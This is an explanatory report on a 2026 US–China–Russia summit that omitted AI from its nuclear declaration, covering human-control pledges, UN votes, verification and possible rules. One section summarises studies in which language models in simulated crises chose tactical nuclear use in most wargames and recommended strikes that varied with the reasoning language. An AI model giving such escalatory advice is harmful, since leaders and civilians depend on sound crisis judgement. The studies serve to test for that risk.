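# Outcome of the US–China–Russia Leaders' Talks on AI and Nuclear Weapons at APEC Shenzhen, November 2026

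## AI in nuclear command and the promises made before 2026

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia, met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint declaration. In it, they promised to hold talks on nuclear risks but did not mention artificial intelligence (AI).

The trilateral meeting took place at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific economies. Eight days earlier, press reports had named AI in nuclear command as a likely area of agreement. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a Newsweek analysis (Croucher, 2026), lists the Shenzhen declaration's subjects as United Nations reform, refined fuel supplies, the reach of international courts, and nuclear war, but not AI. How much a clause on AI would have added depends on how a nuclear order is made and what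 governments had already promised.

### How a nuclear order comes about

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures, sensors and links by which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. Each country keeps the details secret, but the sequence is broadly the same, and the flight time of an incoming missile limits how long it can take. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, while a missile fired from a submarine near the coast may take ten to fifteen minutes.

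The chain begins with sensors. Satellites with infrared cameras detect the heat of a rocket engine within a minute or so of launch, and ground radars detect the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, suits this work and could help tell a missile's plume from a forest fire or a glint of sunlight. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so the software would have to learn from test launches and simulations. An older automated system failed at this task on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellite software mistook sunlight on high clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because five missiles seemed far too few for a first strike.

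The next stage is warning assessment, when officers have a few minutes to judge whether the signal is real. American practice is to look for agreement between infrared and radar, since one fault is unlikely to affect both. In November 1979 a training scenario ran by mistake on the live computers of the American warning centre in Colorado and showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the raw sensor data, which showed nothing. A program that merged all the feeds into a single probability would save time, but it could also remove the separate check that exposed the 1979 error.

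If the officers believe the warning, commanders advise the leader over a secure line. An American president hears an assessment of the attack and a short list of prepared options. AI could estimate the casualties from each option, forecast the enemy's reply or draft the briefing. A leader with six minutes to choose depends heavily on which options are listed and the estimates for each, so AI could influence the decision without giving any order.

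The leader then decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The American president can order their use without anyone's consent. Russia's published nuclear doctrine also reserves the decision to the president, and in China the authority lies with the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi. AI enters this step only if a state lets a machine make the choice, and none of the three governments has said that it does or wants to.

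Soviet engineers came fairly close to automating nuclear launch in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the "Dead Hand". According to historians, leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and it then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the General Staff. If it detected both, the authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets that broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. People therefore still made the final decision, though not the national leaders, and the system followed fixed rules without machine learning. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

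The launch order is a short coded message. The leader proves his identity, the military command encodes the decision, and transmitters send it to the crews by several routes at once, including satellites, radio stations and aircraft. AI could steer the message around damaged links or look for signs of forgery. Errors are dangerous because a faulty forgery check might block a genuine order or let a false one through.

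At launch, crews check the message against codes they hold, and two or more people must act together before a missile leaves. AI could change targets late or guide the weapon after launch. Analysts usually cite Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, as an example of a nuclear weapon with considerable autonomy after launch.

Governments and analysts use two ideas to sort these possibilities. Human control is the principle that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Decision support is software that gathers, filters or interprets information for the people who decide, but does not issue orders. The two are compatible. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, endorsed both in October 2024, saying that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. A government can therefore keep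 the exact terms of a human-control promise while using AI to analyse satellite images, assess warnings and write the leader's briefing. Any three-way rule would face the harder questions of where to draw the line and how to verify that it is respected, but the earlier promises already differ in how much of the chain they cover.

### The promises of 2022

Britain's Ministry of Defence said in its June 2022 AI policy that, however it used AI in strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". A few weeks later the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised in it to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

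The American promise followed in October 2022, in the Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy. The Biden administration said it would in all cases keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Engineers use "in the loop" to describe a process that cannot finish without a person's action.

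"Informing" is the most important word in these texts because it extends the commitment beyond the decision itself to the warning assessment and advice that precede it. The word "executing" means the commitment also covers the order and the launch. The British sentence of June is looser, since political control of the weapons could mean little more than that an elected leader makes the final decision. Even the stronger wording leaves room for AI. It requires a person to take part in each critical action, but the three governments did not say which actions are critical, or whether an officer who confirms a computer's finding in ten seconds has taken part.

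These are all statements of national policy. They create no obligation under international law and give other states no right to inspect anything. A new government can drop such a policy by publishing another. The US Congress made the idea slightly more permanent in the defence authorisation act of December 2024, which states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. But a statement of policy in an American statute is guidance and carries no penalty.

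### The Lima statement and Russia's silence

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the US State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same promise. China did so six months later. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi met at that year's APEC summit in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

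The Lima statement was the first time China took this position jointly with the United States. The two leaders signed no document. Each government published the sentence in its own account of the meeting, without definitions, a way to verify compliance or a date for further talks. Biden left office nine weeks later.

The Lima statement by Biden and Xi is also narrower than the promises of 2022. It covers only the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, and leaves out the actions that inform or execute that decision, so an American or Chinese warning centre run largely by AI would be consistent with it. That narrowness probably made agreement easier, because neither side had to disclose or give up any system it was building. For the same reason, repeating the statement at Shenzhen with Putin's name added would have changed little inside the three command systems. The gain would have been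 political, because Russia would have joined a position the other two had already taken.

Russia has made no comparable promise. Its nuclear doctrine, which Putin reissued in November 2024, three days after the Lima meeting, comes closest because it gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. But that rule is about who commands, and it predates the debate on AI; the 2020 version of the doctrine had a similar line. It leaves open what machines may do before or after the president decides, and what happens if the president is dead, which is the situation Perimeter is meant to handle.

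In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly took note of the affirmation of human control by China and the United States, and of the 2022 wording, which it credited to France and the United Kingdom alone. It then urged the nuclear-weapon states "that have not yet done so" to publish similar policies. Russia is the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT that the Assembly did not name as having affirmed human control.

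### The General Assembly's vote of December 2025

That resolution, 80/23, was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in NC3. According to SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, governments had long discussed military AI mainly as a question of autonomous weapons, and their attention to military uses more broadly had grown only since 2023.

Mexico sponsored the text, and Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta supported it from the start. Its preamble warns that AI in the command chain could reduce human oversight, distort the setting in which leaders decide, and shorten their "action and response windows". It also warns that accidental or unauthorised nuclear use could result if AI systems malfunction, if intruders tamper with them, or if biased data or design leads to "hallucinations and flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs". The preamble also describes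 AI as a possible aid to verifying disarmament.

In the operative part, the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems, including those that integrate AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they put this into practice. It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and placed the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. Although the text uses the word "demands", General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind member states.

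The Assembly asked for control and oversight of the whole command system, a far wider scope than that of the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi addressed only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The General Assembly's First Committee, which debates disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

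China is not among the nine. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, reported that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. So of the three powers that met in Shenzhen, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution and China abstained.

The Assembly had taken note of affirmations by four governments, none of which voted for the text. The United States, Britain and France opposed it, and China abstained. Mennesson and Harjani called this unsurprising and attributed it to a reluctance to let others regulate the use of nuclear weapons. The votes on single paragraphs, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, fit that explanation. The United States, Britain,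 France and Russia asked for the recorded votes on the text or parts of it. The Assembly kept the paragraph on the technical failings of AI by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. Eight states voted against the paragraph on merely discussing the subject again the following year, and 44 abstained.

The UN's list of countries that supported the technical paragraph in the committee's earlier vote includes Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and has not joined the NPT, but not the United States, China or Russia.

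A vote against the resolution is poor evidence that a government wants machines to decide on nuclear war. A state could accept human control of the decision but reject a demand that covers its entire command system, or object to taking instructions from states without nuclear weapons. American diplomats also objected to UN texts on military AI in general. Speaking about a companion resolution, the US delegation warned against a global regime meant to bring "centralized control over a critical technology", according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* from the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. The association linked the warning to Trump's description of AI as a race that the United States must win.

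That companion resolution, on AI in the military domain, passed by 167 to 5, with Russia and the United States again among the five. China neither opposed it nor abstained. On a third resolution, about lethal autonomous weapons, Russia and the United States voted against and China abstained. Across these three UN votes, a year before Shenzhen, the United States was closer to Russia than to China, its partner in the Lima statement.

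### The review conference of 2026

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them, and in return the five recognised nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament. Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. A review conference issues its final document by consensus, so a single objection can block it.

The NPT Review Conference of spring 2026 ended with no agreed document after four weeks of negotiation. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* describes this as the third failure in a row and lists AI among the technologies that had raised the danger, but AI did not cause the breakdown. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* quotes the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, who said "a very important reason" was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek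 or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the magazine that the US delegation insisted on the sentence and Iran refused it. Iran also objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

By then, the final draft no longer mentioned AI in nuclear command and control, though earlier drafts had, according to the news agency InDepthNews, which reported that Russia alone had opposed the language. If that account is right, the UN votes don't fully show where the governments stood. The United States and China had both withheld support from the Assembly's resolution in December, but a few months later neither objected to some mention of the subject in a document that needed their approval. The account comes from one news report, and the wording of the removed passage matters a great deal, because the United States and China could have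 accepted a sentence as narrow as the Lima statement far more easily than the Assembly's demand. Even so, it is the best evidence from before the Shenzhen talks that Russia would be the hardest of the three governments to bring to a joint sentence on AI.

The AI passage was one of many removed. The Arms Control Association wrote in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the five nuclear powers had methodically forced out every passage committing them to start disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft called on them only to engage in "constructive dialogue".

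### Three arsenals and no treaty limits

The Federation of American Scientists estimated that at the start of 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700 and China 600. Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement bring the Russian and American totals to more than 5,000 each. China had been adding about a hundred warheads a year, so its stockpile has probably grown since, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030.

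China has long resisted American efforts to draw it into formal nuclear negotiations, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Reuters, 2026). A promise about human control avoids this objection because it doesn't require anyone to count or cut warheads.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for data exchanges, notifications and inspections of each other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Verification had therefore largely ceased before the treaty expired in February 2026, which ended the numerical limits as well. A working paper for the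 review conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), described the result as a world without any legally binding, verifiable agreement between nuclear-weapon states on the size or deployment of their arsenals.

New START covered missiles, bombers and warheads but not the software behind them, so its end affects AI indirectly. Data exchanges and inspections help sustain what arms-control specialists call strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or build up its arsenal quickly. They give each side some reason to believe that the other is not preparing a surprise attack. With less of that information, commanders rely more on their own sensors and on quick analysis of their data. AI has the most to offer in these parts of the command chain, which the Lima statement does not cover.

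## What a three-way rule on AI in nuclear forces would have to specify

Biden and Xi's Lima statement fit into one sentence because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A rule that also covered warning centres and planning staffs would need a list of the functions it governed, a definition of AI, a standard for what the responsible person must do, and a way for the other states to check compliance. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), described the task as turning a broad political principle into operational safeguards. SIPRI (2026) noted that academics were still debating what the central term, "meaningful human control", means.

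### Three possible scopes

The narrowest rule would be a launch ban, forbidding any machine to order the use of nuclear weapons. It would cover software that could make the decision or issue a valid launch order by itself, such as a version of the Soviet Perimeter system with no crew in the bunker. Software could still do every other job in the command chain, from assessing warnings to retargeting missiles. A state could nominally comply by seating an officer at a console to press "confirm" within seconds. Its leader could also switch on an automatic system early in a crisis and count that as the human decision, although nobody would make a decision at the moment of launch.

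Critics think a launch ban forbids something no government wants to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes this argument and says the danger is that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed make people more likely to choose war. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, also warned that keeping AI from taking over the arsenal does little to prevent unintended launches. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said "in some form" that people will keep control of the decision, but it is generous to include Russia, which has been silent on AI.

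Governments do have some military reason to automate, however. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because people then have less control. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might find such a system attractive, but a launch ban would prohibit it.

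A wider ban would also cover warning assessment and targeting advice. People would have to judge from the sensor data whether an attack was real, and software could not recommend a response or choose targets. This would be stricter than the UN General Assembly's demand of December 2025, which did not ask states to remove AI. Governments could still use AI for predictive maintenance, one of the uses that Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) says could improve efficiency. They could also put it in conventional weapons. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that such weapons could attack the nuclear command system, and that states without nuclear weapons could have them too.

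The wider ban would conflict with equipment already in service. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that existing early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches. Participants in workshops reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) understood that AI was already used in parts of nuclear command, mainly early warning and signals processing. Negotiators would therefore have to specify which software to allow and which to ban. A state could then relabel a neural network as "signal processing", or move it to an intelligence agency that sends the warning centre ordinary text reports. In the second case, officers at the centre could honestly say that they used no AI. The European Leadership Network (2025), a London think tank, expected the five NPT nuclear powers to be considering AI for systems that supply information to the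 command chain as well as for the chain itself.

The wider ban might also forbid useful AI-based advice. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that such advice should be compared with the help a president gets now, and that more of it could be an improvement in a crisis.

The loosest rule would require each state to test its AI systems and share information about them, but would let it deploy whatever it judged safe. The rule could cover all five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine, which the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* called for "fail-safe reviews" in every country with nuclear weapons, meaning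 systematic searches for ways a nuclear system could fail dangerously. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* names some of the hazards a review would look for, including invented outputs, exploitable software flaws and too much trust in the machine. A state could nominally comply by testing against easy scenarios, or by sharing a summary that left out the failures.

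Governments could combine these rules. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposed a formal commitment to human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, together with technical talks on automated "firebreaks". These are blocks in the command system that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

### What an alarm would mean

The biggest difference between a launch ban and a wider ban is warning assessment. A short calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, and suppose the chance that an attack is under way at any given check is one in a million. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

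P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

In 100 million checks there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

Such a system would look excellent in daily use. At one check a day, it would give a false alarm about once in 27 years. But an officer who knows that it "detects 99% of attacks" may easily take an alarm to mean a 99% chance of attack, when the actual chance is about 1%.

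The answer depends heavily on some of the assumptions and hardly at all on others:

| Change to the assumptions | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | about 1% |
| The system detects every attack | about 1% |
| False alarms fall to one in a million checks | about 50% |
| Two independent systems of the original quality both raise the alarm | about 99% |
| Two systems both raise the alarm, but one in ten false alarms in one also sets off the other | about 9% |
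| The prior chance of attack rises to one in a thousand | about 91% |

The best argument for using AI in early warning is that reducing false alarms helps a great deal, although better detection adds almost nothing. A wider ban that covered early warning would give up the benefit of fewer false alarms. Adding a second, independent system helps even more, but much of that gain disappears if the two systems share even a tenth of their faults, as they might if one model handled both the infrared and the radar data.

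The last row is the most worrying. If the leader already thinks an attack is fairly likely, an alarm from the same machine goes from almost certainly false to probably true. Nobody can measure that prior probability. In a crisis, the leader would estimate it from intelligence reports that AI may also have helped write.

### How much a person adds

A person who reviews the alarm works like a second detector, and the table suggests that a second detector's value depends on how independent it is of the first. An officer with the raw data and time to think may catch an error, as officers did in 1979, but one who sees only the word "attack" and a confidence score has nothing to check the alarm against.

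Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. Research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that people skip their own checks more often when under mental strain. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is worrying for missile warning, where a good system may give its operators no reason to doubt it for years.

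Kahn and her co-authors also ran one of the few experiments on future officers. They recruited 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could keep or change their answer.

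Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right; when it was wrong, the rates estimated with the statistical model were about 8% and 18%. Both groups also failed to switch on correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which may reflect distrust of the AI, confidence in their first answer, or both.

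Applying these rates to the false-alarm example gives a rough estimate of how much an officer helps. If the officer passes on every real alarm and 8% of the false ones, the share of alarms reaching the leader that are real rises from 1% to about 11%. If the officer passes on 18% of the false ones, the share rises to only about 5%. The officer helps, but roughly nine in ten of the alarms that reach the leader are still false.

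A real warning officer might do worse than the cadets. In the easier rounds, people could check the advice against the picture, and the analysis of wrong advice left out the harder rounds, in which a key feature was hidden. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But a trained officer knows the equipment far better than a cadet knows an imaginary adviser, and people can also err by ignoring a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected the ship's correct identification of it as civilian.

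A useful standard of human control would therefore specify working conditions as well as require a person to be present. It could require that officers see the raw data, record a judgement before the software shows its own, and have the authority to reject an alarm. It would also have to ensure that they have enough time. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* warns that AI, together with cyber and space systems, can shorten the time for verification, consultation and political judgement. The workshop participants expressed less concern about AI outputs that people can check without time pressure than about outputs that nobody can check before a rapid decision.

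### Language models in simulated crises

Ranking options and drafting briefings are natural tasks for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Three studies published in 2026 tested these models on simulated nuclear decisions and found very different results.

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

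All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the story.

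Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models with multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which real country the model advised. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, no model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, but threats of nuclear use made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

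The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The team had no human answers for comparison, and the fixed options left out moves such as private signalling or asking for more information.

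*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether language affects a model's advice on launching a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. In the scenario where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. A further test with English prompts suggested that the language of reasoning was the main cause. Launches were recommended in 93% of runs with an instruction to reason in English and 37% with an instruction to reason in Japanese. Four models recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs whatever the language. The design encouraged this, because a launch guaranteed victory with no downside and the prompt presented the scenario as a board game.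 Touchent chose that framing because several models would not answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

Payne's 95% and the 2% that Jensen's team found differ partly because the studies counted nuclear use differently. Payne counted games that included nuclear use, and an average game contained about 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Payne's models faced an opponent that retaliated, in a contest that one side had to win, while Jensen's models answered single questions.

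These results don't show how a military system with its own data, instructions and safeguards would behave, and AI companies have since released newer models. But they do show that a duty to test would need rules to stop a state from passing by choosing a favourable language, leaving out deadlines or reporting one lucky run. None of the three studies tested prompts in Russian or Chinese, the working languages of two of the three governments that met in Shenzhen.

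### Checking compliance

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification. In the first, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that civilian nuclear material inside a country stays civilian. In the second, arms-control verification, states judge whether the others are keeping to agreed limits. A rule on nuclear command would need something like the second kind.

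Missiles suit arms-control verification because they are large and slow to build. Under START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Inspectors could even distinguish between missiles that looked the same from the outside. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25, which carried a different set of warheads, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

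Inspectors have nothing comparable to count in software. A technician can copy it in seconds and replace it the night after an inspection. Inspectors cannot be sure that the program they examine is the one the warning centre would run in a crisis, and they cannot predict from a neural network's code how it would respond to untested data. Inspections would also expose some of a state's most secret equipment, and what the inspectors learned could help their own government disable it. Human control is even harder to inspect, because it depends on what a few people would do within minutes in a crisis that may never happen.

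Researchers have proposed technical checks for AI in general. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment, which would suit big data centres better than a small model in a bunker. It also cites work on cryptographic proofs, which can show that a particular model produced a given output without revealing the model. One such proof took 803 seconds for a single output of a fairly small model. A leader might have less time than that to make a decision, although a state could produce the proof afterwards. The proof would show which software ran, but not whether the officer considered its output.

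Panda and McKeon consider politics a bigger obstacle than technology. They recommend doing the technical work before an agreement looks likely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. One precedent is the joint experiments of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods.

Governments might still want a promise that they cannot check. It would give officers and lawyers inside each government a reason to object to a dangerous system, and give the other governments a text to cite if evidence of a breach leaked. It could also lead to more detailed talks. Two former US officials on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* treated the American–Chinese position as only a starting point. The three powers have made such promises before: in the 1990s, each pair agreed to stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other, although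 nobody could verify this and crews could restore the old targets within minutes.

A ban on letting a machine order a nuclear launch could probably survive without inspections, because few governments see much advantage in allowing it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the usual warning against relying on promises, since it has no formal verification and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Soviet leaders broke that treaty because they saw a military advantage in the weapons. A promise to keep AI out of warning assessment would be much less likely to hold than a launch ban, since a state that broke it might get faster and better warning, and the others would be unlikely to find out.

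## How AI came onto the agenda of the Shenzhen talks

The preparations began with a disagreement about nuclear disarmament, and AI in nuclear command publicly entered them only eight days before the leaders met. On 21 October 2026, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told the Russian state broadcaster Vesti that the United States wanted to discuss nuclear disarmament with Russia and China, but that China was not inclined to. He said Russia was ready "for both". *Peskov: Russia Is Ready to Discuss Nuclear Disarmament with the US and China* (2026), in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, reported his remarks and noted that the meeting was still only a possibility and had no agenda.

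Russia gave up little by answering this way. If Moscow was willing either to discuss disarmament or to leave it alone, it could look accommodating to Trump while China refused. Peskov added that the leaders would have many other questions to talk about, but he did not mention AI in the remarks that Kommersant reported.

Other Russian officials also discussed a possible meeting. The foreign ministry assessed the chances of one on 10 September, and Deputy Foreign Minister Andrei Rudenko said on 23 October that the agenda must not be one-sided, according to earlier Vesti headlines listed beside Vera Lavrentyeva's *Russia, the US and China Discuss Control over AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Rudenko's remark came two days after Peskov's comments and was probably a warning against a meeting devoted only to the American subject. On 25 October Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy aide, said preparations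 had begun. By 3 November Peskov thought the governments might soon agree to meet.

On 23 October, the Malaysian newspaper The Star reported in *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) that Washington and Beijing were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of Trump and Xi's separate two-way talks in Shenzhen. Those talks were due the same week as the three-way meeting, and officials could build on the 2024 Lima sentence on human control. The idea of a three-way promise may have come from the US–China discussions, though no source confirms this.

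The US government's stated aim for the three-way meeting remained broader. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said around 10 November that Trump intended to meet Xi and Putin at the summit and wanted to discuss nuclear weapons. He also said the governments were still working out a framework. The Russian news site Lenta.ru reported both statements in *A Possible Topic for the Meeting of Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping* (2026). Peskov said the same week that the three governments were exchanging views on the agenda, according to the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik in *Media: China, Russia and the US Try to Reach Agreement on AI in the Nuclear Field* (2026).

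### The South China Morning Post report

On 11 November the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reported that the three countries were trying to settle an agenda on AI and nuclear weapons in time for the summit. It relied on anonymous sources, whom the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* described only as people familiar with the situation (Korovina, *Media Report on Coordination of an Agenda on AI in the Nuclear Sphere*, 2026).

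According to these sources, representatives of the three countries had spent several weeks consulting on the agenda and protocol for a leaders' meeting. They had concentrated on areas where the three could agree, particularly the role of AI in nuclear command and control. Working groups had discussed the use of AI in "critical weapons systems" and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, in *China, Russia and the US Discuss Control over the Use of AI in Nuclear Arsenals* (2026), also cited one source as saying that Beijing saw progress on nuclear and strategic questions as a way to steady its overall relations with the United States.

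The boldest claim was that the talks could produce an agreement on controlling AI in nuclear arsenals. Lavrentyeva attributed it to the anonymous sources, while RT, in *China, Russia and the US Want to Agree an Agenda on AI in the Nuclear Sphere* (2026), quoted it as the newspaper's own sentence. If RT's version is right, the sources described only what the working groups had discussed, and the reporters themselves inferred that an agreement might follow. Both versions made the claim conditional, but some retellings were firmer. Kommersant, in *SCMP Learns of Talks between China, Russia and the US on AI* (2026), wrote that the talks aimed to conclude such an agreement.

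Lavrentyeva's summary also covers the dispute that Peskov had described in October. Washington wanted tighter control over the nuclear weapons of all three countries. Beijing preferred to discuss greater transparency about how states would use their arsenals, as an alternative to talks on strategic stability. Controls on weapons lead to counting and limiting them, which China has long resisted, while transparency about use can consist of statements of doctrine, such as China's existing policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

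A promise about AI would not involve counting warheads, so it could give Trump a nuclear agreement that Xi could accept. This is probably why the sources listed AI among the areas of possible consensus, although none is reported to have given that reason.

### What the reported agreement might have covered

"Control over the use of AI" could mean any of the rules that specialists have proposed, from a ban on letting a machine order a launch to a requirement to test software before using it. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo described this as "limiting or managing" AI's role in nuclear command (Kim, *"AI Nuclear Weapons" a Main Agenda Item*, 2026). That phrase is also ambiguous, because limiting AI would rule out certain uses, while managing it could permit all of them under supervision.

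The phrase about critical weapons systems is vaguer still. It might cover only nuclear forces, or also missile defences, satellites and conventional missiles that could strike a command bunker. Discussing all of these would have been far more ambitious than getting Russia to endorse the Lima sentence, and much harder to finish in a few weeks. The reports contain no draft wording, so nobody outside the talks can tell which of the two the working groups had in mind.

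Lavrentyeva mentions one more possible item, an agreement to ban cyberattacks that use AI against the command, control and communications of nuclear forces. Such a ban would restrict what a state does to its rivals' command systems but not how it runs its own. It is easier to accept than a rule on warning assessment because no government would have to reveal its warning software to the others.

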